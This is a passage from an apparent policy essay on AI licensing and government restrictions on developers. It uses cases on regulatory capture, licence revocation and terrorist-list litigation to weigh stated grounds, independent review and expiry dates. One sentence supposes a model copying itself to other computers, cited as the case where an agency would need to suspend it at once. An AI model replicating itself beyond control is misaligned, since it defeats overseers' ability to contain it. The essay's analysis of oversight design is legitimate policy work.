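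The board could have argued to a judge that state law counted removing stains from teeth as dentistry, and the judge would also have heard from the non-dentists. The commission found that the board had set out to exclude competitors, and ordered it to stop telling non-dentists to close. This evidence comes unusually close to what Carpenter and Moss require because it covers the board's intent and actions as well as the benefit to dentists.

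In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the state's dental board was not immune from competition law. According to ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board*, a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has immunity only if the state has clearly adopted the restriction as its policy and actively supervises it. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that looking only at who sits on the board made little sense, because regulators can fall under an industry's influence in many ways.

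Alito was right that the rule misses other kinds of capture, but courts can check who sits on a board far more easily than where its members' loyalties lie. The ruling would cover a state AI board run by developers but not a federal licensing agency, because American competition law does not apply to the federal government. Congress would have to write any such protection into the agency's statute.

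### Hospitals that can object to a new clinic

Certificate-of-need laws require a healthcare provider to get a state's approval before it opens or expands certain facilities. Congress promoted them in the 1970s to stop hospitals from building wasteful capacity, but withdrew its support in 1986. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 35 states still had them in January 2024. In most of these states, an existing hospital can intervene against a competitor's application, a right that some call the competitor's veto.

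In Kentucky, researchers examined 262 applications from January 2019 to May 2023. Among those that went through a full review, officials rejected 57% of opposed applications and 16% of unopposed ones. Opposed applications took an average of 10.2 months to decide, and unopposed ones took 5.4 months. But hospitals choose which applications to fight, and may pick the weakest or the most threatening, so opposition probably explains only part of the gap.

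Rejection rates can also understate the effect of competitors' opposition. In West Virginia, officials rejected only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because competitors opposed them.

The best evidence on entry comes from a 2024 study by Thomas Stratmann and colleagues, which Courtemanche and Garuccio consider particularly rigorous. It follows the states from 1991 to 2019, during which six of them stopped requiring a certificate for outpatient surgery centres. The study compares changes in those states with changes elsewhere, and allows the effects of repeal to differ from place to place. Repeal increased the number of centres per person by more than 40%, and by more than 90% in rural areas. Six states is a small sample, but this design is much better than simply comparing states with and without the laws, because those states may differ in many other ways.

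Courtemanche and Garuccio found little evidence that the laws raise prices or hospital profits. They suggest that hospitals can't take full advantage of weaker competition because they must negotiate prices with insurers and the same laws limit their expansion. Prices and profits are also hard to measure. The laws seem to have no effect or a harmful effect on the quality of procedures done only in hospitals, but most estimates are favourable for procedures that outpatient centres can also perform.

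The laws' defenders say that surgery centres take the profitable patients and leave hospitals with those who can't pay, which could force some hospitals to close. There is almost no research on closures, so nobody yet knows how often this happens. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, so the review's findings on prices and profits call for some caution. The same funding makes its finding that the laws keep competitors out more credible, because hospitals have little reason to publicise it.

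The main lesson for AI is that a licensing system can exclude competitors even if officials make every decision themselves. An incumbent with a right to object can delay a rival for months, and a model released ten months late may already be out of date.

### How Klubrádió lost its frequency

Officials can turn licensing rules against a political opponent without a competitor's help. A media expert told Courthouse News that Klubrádió, a Hungarian radio station, was one of the few broadcasters that consistently criticised the government and gave airtime to opposition politicians. Its seven-year licence, granted in 2014, could be renewed for five years. The media regulator refused to renew it because the station had twice broken a rule on monthly reports about its broadcasting quotas (Brussels Signal, *EU rules Hungary violated freedom of expression with radio shutdown*, 2026). Hungarian law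 made refusal automatic after a repeated breach, even a minor one.

The regulator then invited bids for the frequency and declared Klubrádió's bid invalid, citing the station's negative net worth and errors in its programme schedule. In February 2021 the station went off the air and moved online.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled in February that Hungary had broken EU law, which requires states to allocate frequencies by objective, transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria. The court considered automatic refusal for minor breaches disproportionate. According to Eunews (2026), it also found that the station could have corrected the errors in its schedule without affecting the bid, and that the invitation to bid had not listed negative net worth as a ground for exclusion. The court could make these findings without proof that officials wanted to silence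 a critic.

But the ruling came five years after the station lost its frequency. *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól* (Molnár, 2026) reports that Gábor Polyák, who has since become head of the regulator, apologised to Klubrádió in October 2026 but did not think it was automatically entitled to a frequency. According to *Három fővárosi rádiós frekvenciát pályáztathat a közeljövőben a médiatanács* (Ancsy, 2026), Polyák expects bidding to open in early 2027 and the winner to start broadcasting in the middle of that year. Even if Klubrádió wins, it will have been off the air for more than six years by then.

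The case also shows the limits of precise rules. A rule that revokes a station's licence after two late or faulty reports is clear and leaves officials no discretion. But its severity makes it dangerous, because almost any licence holder will eventually make two small mistakes, and officials can look harder for them at a station they dislike.

### From Altman's testimony to a federal bill

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley's framework called for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, with strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to prevent capture. Smith describes how such a system could require separate permissions for the data centre, the training run and the release. Checks at all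 three stages would give better protection against theft and accidents, but a newcomer could be held up at each one.

Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, with Blumenthal as a cosponsor. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever the department requested, including code and model weights. Releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to a Senate committee the day Hawley introduced it, and Legisletter lists no action since.

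The bill stops short of full licensing, because developers would have to take part in the tests but not pass them. However, it would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" would be a poor basis for licensing, because it includes significant erosion of economic competition or labour markets. A much better model takes customers from other companies and may replace workers, so if such incidents became a ground for refusing a licence, an incumbent could cite the definition against almost any successful competitor.

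A flat daily fine also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Thirty days at the minimum rate would cost $30 million, which is 0.3% of yearly revenue for the large developer in the earlier example and 60% for the small one.

### Would licensing protect the largest AI companies?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, called a licence an inherently anti-competitive "vehicle for incumbent enrichment" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). FCC broadcasting licences originally required holders to promote diverse voices and fairness. Wheeler writes that the industry gradually got these duties weakened or removed, while the licences made their holders rich and politically powerful. He also doubts that AI licensing would work, because anyone can download and modify an open model.

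The comparison with radio is only partly convincing. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so a licence for one excludes the other. An AI agency could license every developer that met its standards, as drug regulators can approve several medicines for one disease. Wheeler instead proposes a new regulator that would set standards for all AI providers. This would avoid privileging a few companies, but it could impose compliance costs on the small companies that Altman's proposal would have exempted.

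Supporters of licensing reply that size thresholds spare small firms. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips almost ten months at 40% of their top speed. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million, nearly three times the yearly revenue of the small developer in the example. That developer would not need a licence unless investors paid for a much larger training run.

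The reply works for most start-ups, but not for a newcomer that has raised billions of dollars to catch up with the leaders. Incumbents have most reason to fear this kind of competitor, and it would cross the threshold before it had much revenue to pay for compliance. Falling chip prices will also bring more companies over a fixed threshold, so the legislature has to keep adjusting it.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the US Food and Drug Administration's system as mandatory testing combined with a veto, and suggests that it may depend partly on the industry having few companies, whose tests the regulator can observe. An AI regulator might therefore find a small industry easier to supervise and do little to help newcomers join it. Drug companies also have strong incentives to stay on good terms with the FDA, since their future profits depend on its approval of new products.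 An AI developer that relied on a regulator's approval in the same way would have another reason not to criticise officials.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, no one has yet shown that AI companies captured licensing policy. Altman asked for licensing, but Congress has not passed it, so incumbents have gained nothing from it yet. He later told senators, in May 2025, that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Critics could answer that his company now preferred to deal informally with the White House, an arrangement that Londoño (2026) calls a "licensing system in disguise" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. Either way, the risk that competitors will be excluded depends more on how the rules are designed than on whether Altman is sincere.

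### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers without requiring permission to release a model. They impose duties and fine developers that breach them. California's law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, require incident reports within 72 hours, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

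These laws are much harder for a competitor or a hostile official to use against a rival, because nobody can keep a model off the market by delaying an application. A revenue threshold also protects a well-funded newcomer better than a computing threshold does. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $10 million compliance cost would be 2% of revenue. But a revenue threshold misses a developer that trains a dangerous model before earning anything.

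The fines are also small for the largest developers. One million dollars is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, so it would hardly deter a profitable release. A fine also comes after the harm. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, these laws would mainly ensure that the developer had published its safety plan beforehand. They are a sensible minimum, but not a substitute for a power to stop the most dangerous releases.

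### Which grounds for revocation invite misuse?

If a legislature does create a licence, the grounds for taking it away will largely determine how easily someone can misuse it.

| Ground for revocation | How someone could misuse it | A safer version | What the safer version costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer is not "fit" or "trustworthy" | Officials cite its politics or a contract dispute | The model fails a published technical test | The test may miss a new danger |
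| A competitor complains | The competitor uses the agency to cause delay | A complaint can only start an investigation, and the agency tests the complainant's models too | The agency needs more time and staff |
| The developer has broken any rule twice | Officials search for small mistakes | Penalties rise with the seriousness of the breach | A reckless developer may treat early fines as a business expense |
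| The model has a serious fault | Officials revoke the licence before the developer can respond | The developer gets a fixed period to correct the fault | Users may exploit the fault in the meantime |

Published technical tests give rivals the best protection, but only if the agency applies them to models already on sale as well as new ones. American trucking law in the 1930s instead gave existing carriers "grandfather" rights, while newcomers had to apply for approval. If an incumbent helps write a test that its own older models never have to pass, it can push for a very strict standard without putting those models at risk.

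Giving the developer a chance to correct a fault is the hardest safeguard to reconcile with a real emergency. The agency could require the developer to switch off the affected function immediately while the rest of the model stays available. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 suggests that a narrower remedy can be practical. But if a model were copying itself to other computers, the agency would need to suspend the whole model before hearing from the developer.

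Safeguards against revocation can also harm competition, because they protect companies that already have a licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. American courts generally protect an existing licence more strongly than the hope of getting one. An incumbent could therefore receive a hearing and time to correct its faults, while a newcomer waits indefinitely for an answer. The law should set a deadline for the agency to decide on each application and let applicants correct mistakes too, as Klubrádió should have been able to correct its programme schedule.

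## Do stated grounds and independent review stop misuse?

Stated grounds and independent review expose weak cases for restricting someone, but with security blacklists this has usually happened years after the harm was done. Stated grounds are written reasons tied to a test set in advance. Independent review is examination by a body that the decision-maker cannot appoint, instruct or dismiss. Governments have blacklisted groups and companies for decades, and courts have reviewed enough of these decisions to show what makes the two safeguards work. Some targets had been violent, so their cases also show how the safeguards perform when the danger is real.

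### What a written reason does

An official who gives a written reason commits to a claim that others can test. A company can only deny being a security risk if the government doesn't say why it is one. But if the government writes that the company's model produced working malware, an outside tester can try to repeat the result and then check whether a competitor's model does the same. The same-facts test depends on such a claim, and it was inconclusive for the Fable 5 order because officials had offered two different reasons.

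The leading European case concerns the People's Mojahedin of Iran, an exile group that fought both the Shah and the Islamic Republic and said it had renounced military activity in June 2001. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, put the group on its terrorist list in May 2002 and froze its funds. To list a group, the Council legally needed precise information showing that a national authority, usually a court, had already taken a decision against it, such as opening an investigation. The Council also had to review every name on the list at least every six months.

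The EU's Court of First Instance (2006) annulled the listing that December. Before the group sued, the Council had not told it what the evidence was, and none of the Council's decisions mentioned a national ruling. Even after asking the Council and the British government about this at the hearing, the judges could not work out which national decision the listing relied on.

The judgment in *Organisation des Modjahedines du peuple d'Iran v. Council* (full text on Refworld) sets out rules that would suit an AI restriction well. The Council may freeze funds without warning, because a group that knew in advance could move its money. But it must give its reasons with the order or as soon as possible afterwards. Those reasons can't just repeat the wording of the law, and the Council can't give them for the first time in court, because the target would have had to write its challenge without knowing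 them. The Council may withhold some details for overriding reasons of security or foreign relations.

The ban on late reasons blocks a common kind of pretext, in which officials act first and look for a justification once somebody sues.

### Four wind farms in Oregon

A US court set a similar rule in a case about foreign investment. The president may block a foreign purchase that threatens national security, on the advice of a committee of agencies called CFIUS. The statute exempts the president's decision from court review. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon, close to US Navy training airspace. President Obama ordered it to sell them that September. He stated in the order that there was credible evidence that Ralls might threaten national security, which was little more than a restatement of the legal test.

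A lower court sided with the government because Ralls had known that a decision was coming and had submitted its views, according to Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review Are Entitled*. In July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* explains that Ralls could not address the government's concerns because it did not know what they were. The court held that Ralls was entitled to notice of the intended action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence.

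Ralls had pointed out that other foreign-made turbines already stood in and around the same airspace. Whether that was a good comparison depended on the reason for the order. If officials feared that tall turbines would interfere with flights, every wind farm in the area raised the same problem. If they feared that someone would spy on the Navy from the site, the other turbines were irrelevant because the concern was the owner's nationality.

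Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, noted that no federal court had considered due process in CFIUS reviews before the Ralls case. The due process right is narrow. As JD Supra pointed out, a company can see and answer unclassified material, but it cannot challenge the president's final decision, and the government may withhold classified evidence. The government later produced unclassified documents, and the two sides settled in 2015. Ralls sold the wind farms. The ruling did more to improve the procedure for later buyers than to help Ralls.

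### When officials find another reason

After its 2006 defeat, the Council kept the People's Mojahedin (PMOI) on the EU terrorist list but promised the group a statement of reasons and a month to reply, Agence Europe (2007) reported. By April 2007 it had explained its listings of 29 groups and 34 people. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch had warned in *Successful challenge to EU terrorist list by PMOI* that an effective remedy was still a long way off, and this proved correct.

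The Council's stated reason was that Britain had banned the group. That reason was at least specific enough to be tested, and it failed when British judges ruled against the ban. Britain removed the group from its own list on June 24, 2008. Three weeks later the Council listed it again, citing a French criminal investigation opened in 2001. The Court of First Instance's *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v Council of the European Union* (2008) records that the British reviewers had already considered that French police raided offices near Paris in 2003, arrested many people and found a substantial sum of money. The reviewers noted that no prosecutions had followed. The Council replied that French prosecutors had added new charges against alleged members in 2007.

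The European judges annulled this listing too, in December 2008. The Council had not shown the group the new information before relisting it, and had refused to show some of it even to the court, according to the European Court of Justice (2008). The Council removed the group in January 2009, and France lost an appeal in 2011.

Spaventa (2009), in *Case T-256/07, People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Council*, explains why the organization's first two court wins achieved little. The Council regularly replaced its list, so by the time the court annulled one decision, a newer one was in force. Only the third ruling, made under an urgent procedure, struck down a listing that still applied.

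A duty to give reasons constrains officials only until they find another reason. A captured official can also give a reason that is specific and true but omit that an ally has done the same thing. A judge who reads only the target's file will not notice the omission. A legislature could require an official who restricts one frontier AI developer to explain within a few days why the others do not meet the same test, because a false explanation would be easier to expose than a hidden motive.

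### Kadi and the burden of proof

Reviewers differ a lot in how much they make the government prove. In October 2001 the United Nations put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of al-Qaeda's supporters without giving him reasons or a hearing, and the EU froze his assets because of the listing. The EU's lower court refused in 2005 to review the freeze in any depth, because the EU was only carrying out a Security Council decision.

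The EU's highest court reversed this in September 2008. As Spaventa explains, it held that fundamental rights apply to EU laws even when they implement a UN decision. It gave the EU three months to fix the procedure. Officials sent Kadi a short summary of reasons, considered his reply and froze his assets again.

He sued again and won in 2010, and the highest court upheld that result in July 2013. This second ruling is more useful to other targets. The judges held that the authorities must show their reasons are well founded, and that a target does not have to prove he is harmless. They examined each allegation and found one too vague to answer and the rest unsupported by evidence. But they also said a single reason is enough if it is detailed, supported by evidence and serious enough to justify the freeze. So an official with a bad motive and one good reason would still win, much as under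 the *Mt. Healthy* rule.

Kadi's assets were already free by then, because the UN had removed him from its list in October 2012. Partly in response to cases like his, the Security Council had created an ombudsperson, appointed by the UN secretary-general, to examine requests for removal. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off unless every member of the sanctions committee objects or the matter goes to the Security Council itself. On the US Entity List, by contrast, a single agency's objection keeps a company listed. The ombudsperson's work has led to the removal of dozens of names, but one weakness is that governments do not have to share secret evidence with the office.

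### A "perverse" refusal

Britain has had a special tribunal for appeals against bans on terrorist groups since 2001. The Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission sits in panels of three, including at least one current or former senior judge. The minister who appoints its members is not the one who imposes bans. The commission can read secret evidence and order the home secretary to ask Parliament to lift a ban.

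The commission does not always side with applicants, and it dismissed an appeal by the People's Mojahedin in 2002. In September 2006 the home secretary refused to lift the ban on the organisation, and a group of British parliamentarians appealed. British law allowed him to keep the ban only if he believed that the organisation was "concerned in terrorism", which covers committing, preparing or encouraging it. In November 2007 the commission called his conclusion "perverse". It held that a reasonable person could honestly have believed only that the organisation no longer met any of the legal criteria.

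The government tried to appeal and failed in May 2008. The Court of Appeal had also read the secret evidence and thought it weakened the government's case. This is the best argument for letting reviewers see everything, because a judge without access to the file might have assumed it held something damning and deferred to the minister.

The commission succeeded because it could judge from all the evidence whether the belief was reasonable. When the European court reviewed a ban on the same group, it at first checked mainly whether the Council had followed the right procedure. The Council could correct a procedural fault and keep the ban.

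### Xiaomi's eight weeks

Among the cases reviewed here, Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and other electronics, won the fastest. A 1998 law, later amended, lets the Pentagon list companies owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or a Chinese government ministry. The Pentagon listed Xiaomi on January 14, 2021, in the last week of President Trump's first term, and an executive order would have barred Americans from buying its shares starting in mid-March. Xiaomi sued in Washington two weeks after the listing.

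In its written reasons, the Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras observed that these technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. Hundreds of other business people had also received the award, including the head of an infant formula company. Contreras was applying something close to the same-facts test, because facts true of so many companies could not explain why the Pentagon had picked Xiaomi.

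On March 12 he suspended the listing, three days before the investment ban was due to start. He doubted that serious security interests were at stake, since the Pentagon had left the power unused for almost twenty years and then made a flurry of listings as the administration was ending. The Biden administration chose not to continue the case, and the court formally removed Xiaomi from the list in May.

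Xiaomi had three advantages that other targets may lack. The Pentagon had put its reasons in writing and they were weak, a judge could grant interim relief before the damage was done, and a new administration had no stake in the decision. The Pentagon has since written fuller reasons. In 2025 a judge in the same court upheld the listings of two other Chinese companies, Hesai and the drone maker DJI, under a newer law, although an appeals court ruled in Hesai's favour in August 2026.

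### Palestine Action

The British litigation over Palestine Action shows what happens when a target is partly guilty of what the government alleges. The group, founded in 2020, damaged the property of arms companies and other businesses that it linked to Israel's military. British law counts serious property damage as terrorism if it is meant to advance a political cause and influence the government. Once the government bans a group, it is a crime to belong to it or invite support for it.

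In its public reasons for the ban, the government cited three attacks, on sites in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol, with damage running into millions of pounds. The High Court's *Ammori v SSHD* (2025) reproduces these reasons. A group of experts from several departments had unanimously advised in March 2025 that the home secretary could ban the organisation. She announced the ban on June 23, three days after activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on two planes.

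Huda Ammori, a co-founder, sued before the ban took effect. The courts have since gone back and forth.

| Date | Decision | Effect on the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 4, 2025 | Two courts refuse interim relief on the same day | Starts at midnight |
| July 30, 2025 | A judge allows part of the case to go ahead | None |
| February 13, 2026 | High Court finds the ban unlawful | Stays in force |
| June 15, 2026 | Court of Appeal finds the ban lawful | Stays in force |
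| November 5, 2026 | Supreme Court reserves its judgment | Stays in force |

In *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (February 2026), the High Court ruled against the government on two of four grounds. The judges accepted that the group promoted its cause through crime and that a few of its actions met the legal definition of terrorism. But they thought these actions were too few to justify a ban that also restricted peaceful supporters, and that ordinary criminal law could deal with the group's other crimes. They also found that the home secretary had departed from her own published policy, which they held required a reason for banning this group in particular. She had counted the extra powers that any ban gives the police as a reason for imposing this one.

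The Court of Appeal rejected both points in *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). It said that the policy was never meant to limit the minister's discretion, and that judges should give wide respect to her assessment of future risk. It stressed that the group operated through secret cells and that its activities were becoming more serious. The court accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on some lawful speech, but found it proportionate.

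I think the High Court had the better argument about the policy, whether or not the ban itself was right. Every ban gives the police extra powers, so those powers can't explain why a government bans one group and not a similar one. If officials may count those powers as a reason for a ban, a potential target can learn very little from the published policy. The government's best reply is that publishing criteria in advance shouldn't stop a minister from responding to a threat she didn't foresee. Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, complains that ministers now have broad powers under a law that was already broad.

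There is little evidence that the ban was a pretext. Ammori alleged an improper purpose and pointed to pressure from pro-Israel groups. The judge who considered the claim in July 2025 found nothing to suggest that the minister had acted to suppress views she disliked. The experts had also given their advice three months before the break-in. The dispute is about how broad the legal power should be, and neither stated grounds nor review can settle that.

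The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported that by early November 2026 police had made more than 3,000 arrests in connection with the ban, and that the Supreme Court had heard that only three of Palestine Action's 385 actions met the definition of terrorism. If the court now quashes the ban, the ban will have been in force for well over a year.

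### How often does winning help?

Famous victories can make independent review look more effective than it is. Spaventa found that by 2009 every admissible challenge to the EU's terrorist list had succeeded, but always because of a serious procedural fault. There were only a handful of applicants, and their success against a government that gave no reasons is weak evidence of how a more careful government would fare. Several of them also stayed on the list despite winning.

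| Target | Restricted from | First win in court | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's Mojahedin, US list | 1997 | 2001 | Removed in 2012 |
| People's Mojahedin, British ban | 2001 | 2007 | Lifted in 2008 |
| People's Mojahedin, EU list | 2002 | 2006 | Removed in 2009 |
| Yassin Kadi, EU freeze | 2001 | 2008 | Removed in 2012 |
| José María Sison, EU list | 2002 | 2007 | Removed in 2009 |
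| Kurdistan Workers' Party, EU list | 2002 | 2008 | Relisted for years afterwards |
| Al-Aqsa, a Dutch charity, EU list | 2003 | 2007 | Highest court upheld the listing in 2012 |
| Ralls | 2012 | 2014 | Sold the wind farms |
| Xiaomi | 2021 | 2021 | Removed after four months |
| Palestine Action | 2025 | 2026 | Ban still in force |

All ten targets won at least once, and six eventually got free of the restrictions. Only Xiaomi got free in less than six years. The American case of the People's Mojahedin is the most discouraging. The appeals court in Washington ordered a fairer procedure in 2001 and again in 2010, but left the group on the list both times. The State Department removed it only after the court set a deadline in 2012.

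The table leaves out everyone who sued and lost, and the much larger number who never sued. Britain has banned more than 80 groups under its terrorism law, and on the published record the appeal commission has only once forced the government to lift a ban it was still defending. That low success rate is a better guide to a typical target's chances than the word "perverse", but it doesn't show that the commission is weak, because most of the banned groups are probably dangerous.

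### Secret evidence and cleared advocates

Officials often object that they can't show a suspected enemy their sources. To address this, Britain has since 1997 used special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who read the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party in a closed hearing. Palestine Action had a special advocate within two weeks of the ban taking effect (*R (Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, High Court, 2025).

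Once special advocates have read the secret file, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent. They can point out inconsistencies in the evidence, but they can't ask the client whether he was in another city on the day in question. In 2009 Britain's highest court reduced this problem for people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects without a trial. It ruled that they must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. The government dropped some of the orders rather than disclose that much.

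The flaw may matter less for an AI company. Much of the evidence would be results from tests of the company's own model, which the company could check if officials described the test. Officials would still have to keep a source inside a foreign intelligence service secret. An advocate in such a case would also need an engineer with security clearance, and special advocates have long complained that they can seldom call expert witnesses.

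### Review within days

An emergency order can take effect at once and be reviewed within days, which answers the objection that waiting for a court could let a dangerous actor do irreversible harm. Britain does this with the measures that replaced control orders. The home secretary normally needs a judge's permission first, but can act alone in an urgent case, and a court must then start examining the decision within seven days. Judges very rarely refuse at this stage, because they ask only whether the decision is "obviously flawed". A fuller hearing comes later.

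Palestine Action also got a quick hearing, a week after Ammori filed her claim, but it came too soon for the judge to consider any secret evidence. He had to weigh the harm of wrongly keeping the ban against the harm of wrongly suspending it, and he decided that the public interest favoured keeping it. Courts can review a restriction within days, but a review that fast tends to be shallow, and a shallow review will favour the government.

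A specialist tribunal gives little protection if its procedure begins with a request to the person who made the mistake. The government argued that Ammori should use the appeal commission instead of the High Court. She would first have had to ask the home secretary, who had made the decision, to reverse it. The commission would probably not have heard an appeal before the middle of 2026, and winning there would not have cancelled earlier convictions. The judge therefore let her go to the High Court.

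Judges can also take away the value of a win by keeping the restriction in place during an appeal. In *Huda Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the High Court quashed the ban and in the next paragraph suspended its decision until the government's appeal was over. That protects the public if the appeal succeeds, as this one did. But an AI developer kept offline for a few more months could lose most of what it was suing to save.

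Interim relief can do harm when the danger is real. In the invented example of 100 developers, the middle test led to 16 orders, 7 against dangerous developers and 9 against harmless ones. Suppose that judges suspend 6 of the 9 mistaken orders but also 1 of the 7 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if leaving a dangerous developer alone does less than 6 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. If better evidence lets judges suspend only 1 in 70 correct orders, while still suspending 6 of every 9 mistaken ones, the threshold rises to 60 times as much harm.

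Whether a judge suspends an order before the full hearing should depend on what the model might do. A judge could readily suspend an order about minor software flaws. If the government has credible evidence that a model helps people make biological weapons, the judge should usually leave the order in place and hear the full case within weeks. The EU court took more than four years to decide the first People's Mojahedin case. It decided the third less than five months after the group filed it, giving judgment the day after the hearing, though even that would be slow for AI.

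### Experts, and who appoints them

Judges know little about frontier models, so they may defer to whichever officials seem to understand them. Governments already use expert panels to make up for judges' lack of knowledge, but a panel inside government can make judges defer even more. The experts who advised on Palestine Action worked for government departments and agencies, and the Court of Appeal cited their advice as a reason to trust the minister. The experts may well have been right, but if a faction controlled those departments, its own staff would be supplying the advice that persuaded judges to trust the minister.

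A panel that serves the court avoids this problem. In 2015 the US Congress created a pool of outside lawyers and technical experts with security clearance to assist the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. The judges, not the intelligence agencies, choose them. In 2018, after hearing from some of these experts, the court found the FBI's rules for searching its surveillance data inadequate, and an appeals court largely agreed the next year. But the judges decide when to call on the experts, and they hear most applications without them.

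An AI court could use the same arrangement, with evaluators who can rerun a disputed test on the target's model and its competitors' models. The court would have to exclude anyone with a financial interest in a developer, but retired staff and university researchers could fill some places.

Experts can establish what a model does, but to establish why an official acted, a reviewer needs the emails, drafts and meeting notes from before the decision. Ammori's claim of improper purpose failed before the case reached a full hearing, after the government had disclosed the documents the minister considered. These included the formal advice, where anyone is unlikely to record a bad motive. The EU court can annul a decision for misuse of power, but it also depends on what the file contains. In the Anthropic litigation, the judge who found retaliation could compare the official reasons with the negotiators'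 own emails and public posts.

Giving every target access to internal records would expose honest officials to repeated searches of their correspondence, and they would soon stop writing things down. A sensible rule would require the target to show first that officials did not restrict a comparable actor. If it can, the reviewer should read the records privately and make the government explain the difference in treatment.

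## Do expiry dates end restrictions, or are they simply renewed?

Officials usually renew a restriction they want to keep. India has banned the same student group nine times since 2001, and American presidents have kept one national emergency in force since 1979. Expiry dates have worked better when another body had to agree to the renewal and had new information about how officials were using the power. Even then, a short restriction on an AI model may do most of its commercial damage before it expires.

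### How expiry is meant to work

A sunset clause can end a power or a single order made under it. Once a power expires, officials can't issue new orders under it, but if only an order expires, they can issue another the next day. The AI testing bill that Senator Hawley introduced in 2025 would end a whole programme after seven years, whereas a 90-day limit on the withdrawal of one model would end only that withdrawal.

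A duty to review a restriction periodically is weaker than an expiry date, because the restriction continues if nobody acts. The EU had to review its terrorist list every six months, yet the People's Mojahedin stayed on it for more than six years.

An expiry date requires people who want a restriction to continue to act, and ideally to give fresh reasons. This should end restrictions that nobody would still defend, including honest errors that nobody corrected. Expiry dates are less useful against capture, since an official who restricted a rival on purpose will remember to seek renewal. They can even help that official, because the rival has a reason to please whoever decides on the next renewal.

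### Nine bans on one student group

India first banned the Students' Islamic Movement of India (SIMI) in September 2001, accusing it of supporting militants and wanting to replace the secular state with Islamic rule. It used the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, under which bans originally lasted two years and now last five. The government must refer each ban to a tribunal, which has six months to decide whether there was "sufficient cause" for it. India has banned SIMI nine times, according to the latest tribunal order (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2024).

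| Ban announced | Term | Tribunal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 | 2 years | Confirmed |
| September 2003 | 2 years | Confirmed |
| February 2006 | 2 years | Confirmed |
| February 2008 | 2 years | Refused, but the ban continued |
| February 2010 | 2 years | Confirmed |
| February 2012 | 2 years | Confirmed |
| February 2014 | 5 years | Confirmed |
| January 2019 | 5 years | Confirmed |
| January 2024 | 5 years | Confirmed |

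The ban lapsed only once, for about four and a half months before February 2006. Since then, the government has announced each new ban a day or two before the old one was due to expire.

In August 2008 the tribunal refused to confirm the fourth ban on SIMI. The government went to the Supreme Court, which suspended the tribunal's decision and referred the matter to a larger bench, so SIMI stayed banned.

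The tribunal consists of one serving High Court judge, whom the government chooses for each ban. The judge has a secure job and can rule against the government, as one did in 2008, but the tribunal is not fully independent because the government picks its only member. It also hears little from the other side, because belonging to a banned group is a crime and few people will come forward to defend one. In 2024 the police announced the proceedings in newspapers, on the radio and by loudspeaker, and in Hyderabad they pasted a notice at a metro station on the site of SIMI's former head office.

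The government did give fresh reasons in 2024. Several of its 28 grounds were about alleged plots since the previous ban. But 11 were about cases the authorities had opened between 2006 and 2014, and 10 described former members, some of whom had allegedly joined other organisations. Some of the convictions it cited were for belonging to the banned group, so earlier bans had helped produce the evidence for renewal.

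The government's list of convictions also includes those of 49 people for a series of bombings in Ahmedabad in 2008. But a renewal in 2024 is supposed to be based on the danger SIMI posed in 2024, not in 2008. According to Asianet Newsable, the Supreme Court declined to go into the details when a petitioner asked whether SIMI still posed a serious threat. The current ban runs until January 2029.

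### American emergencies that never end

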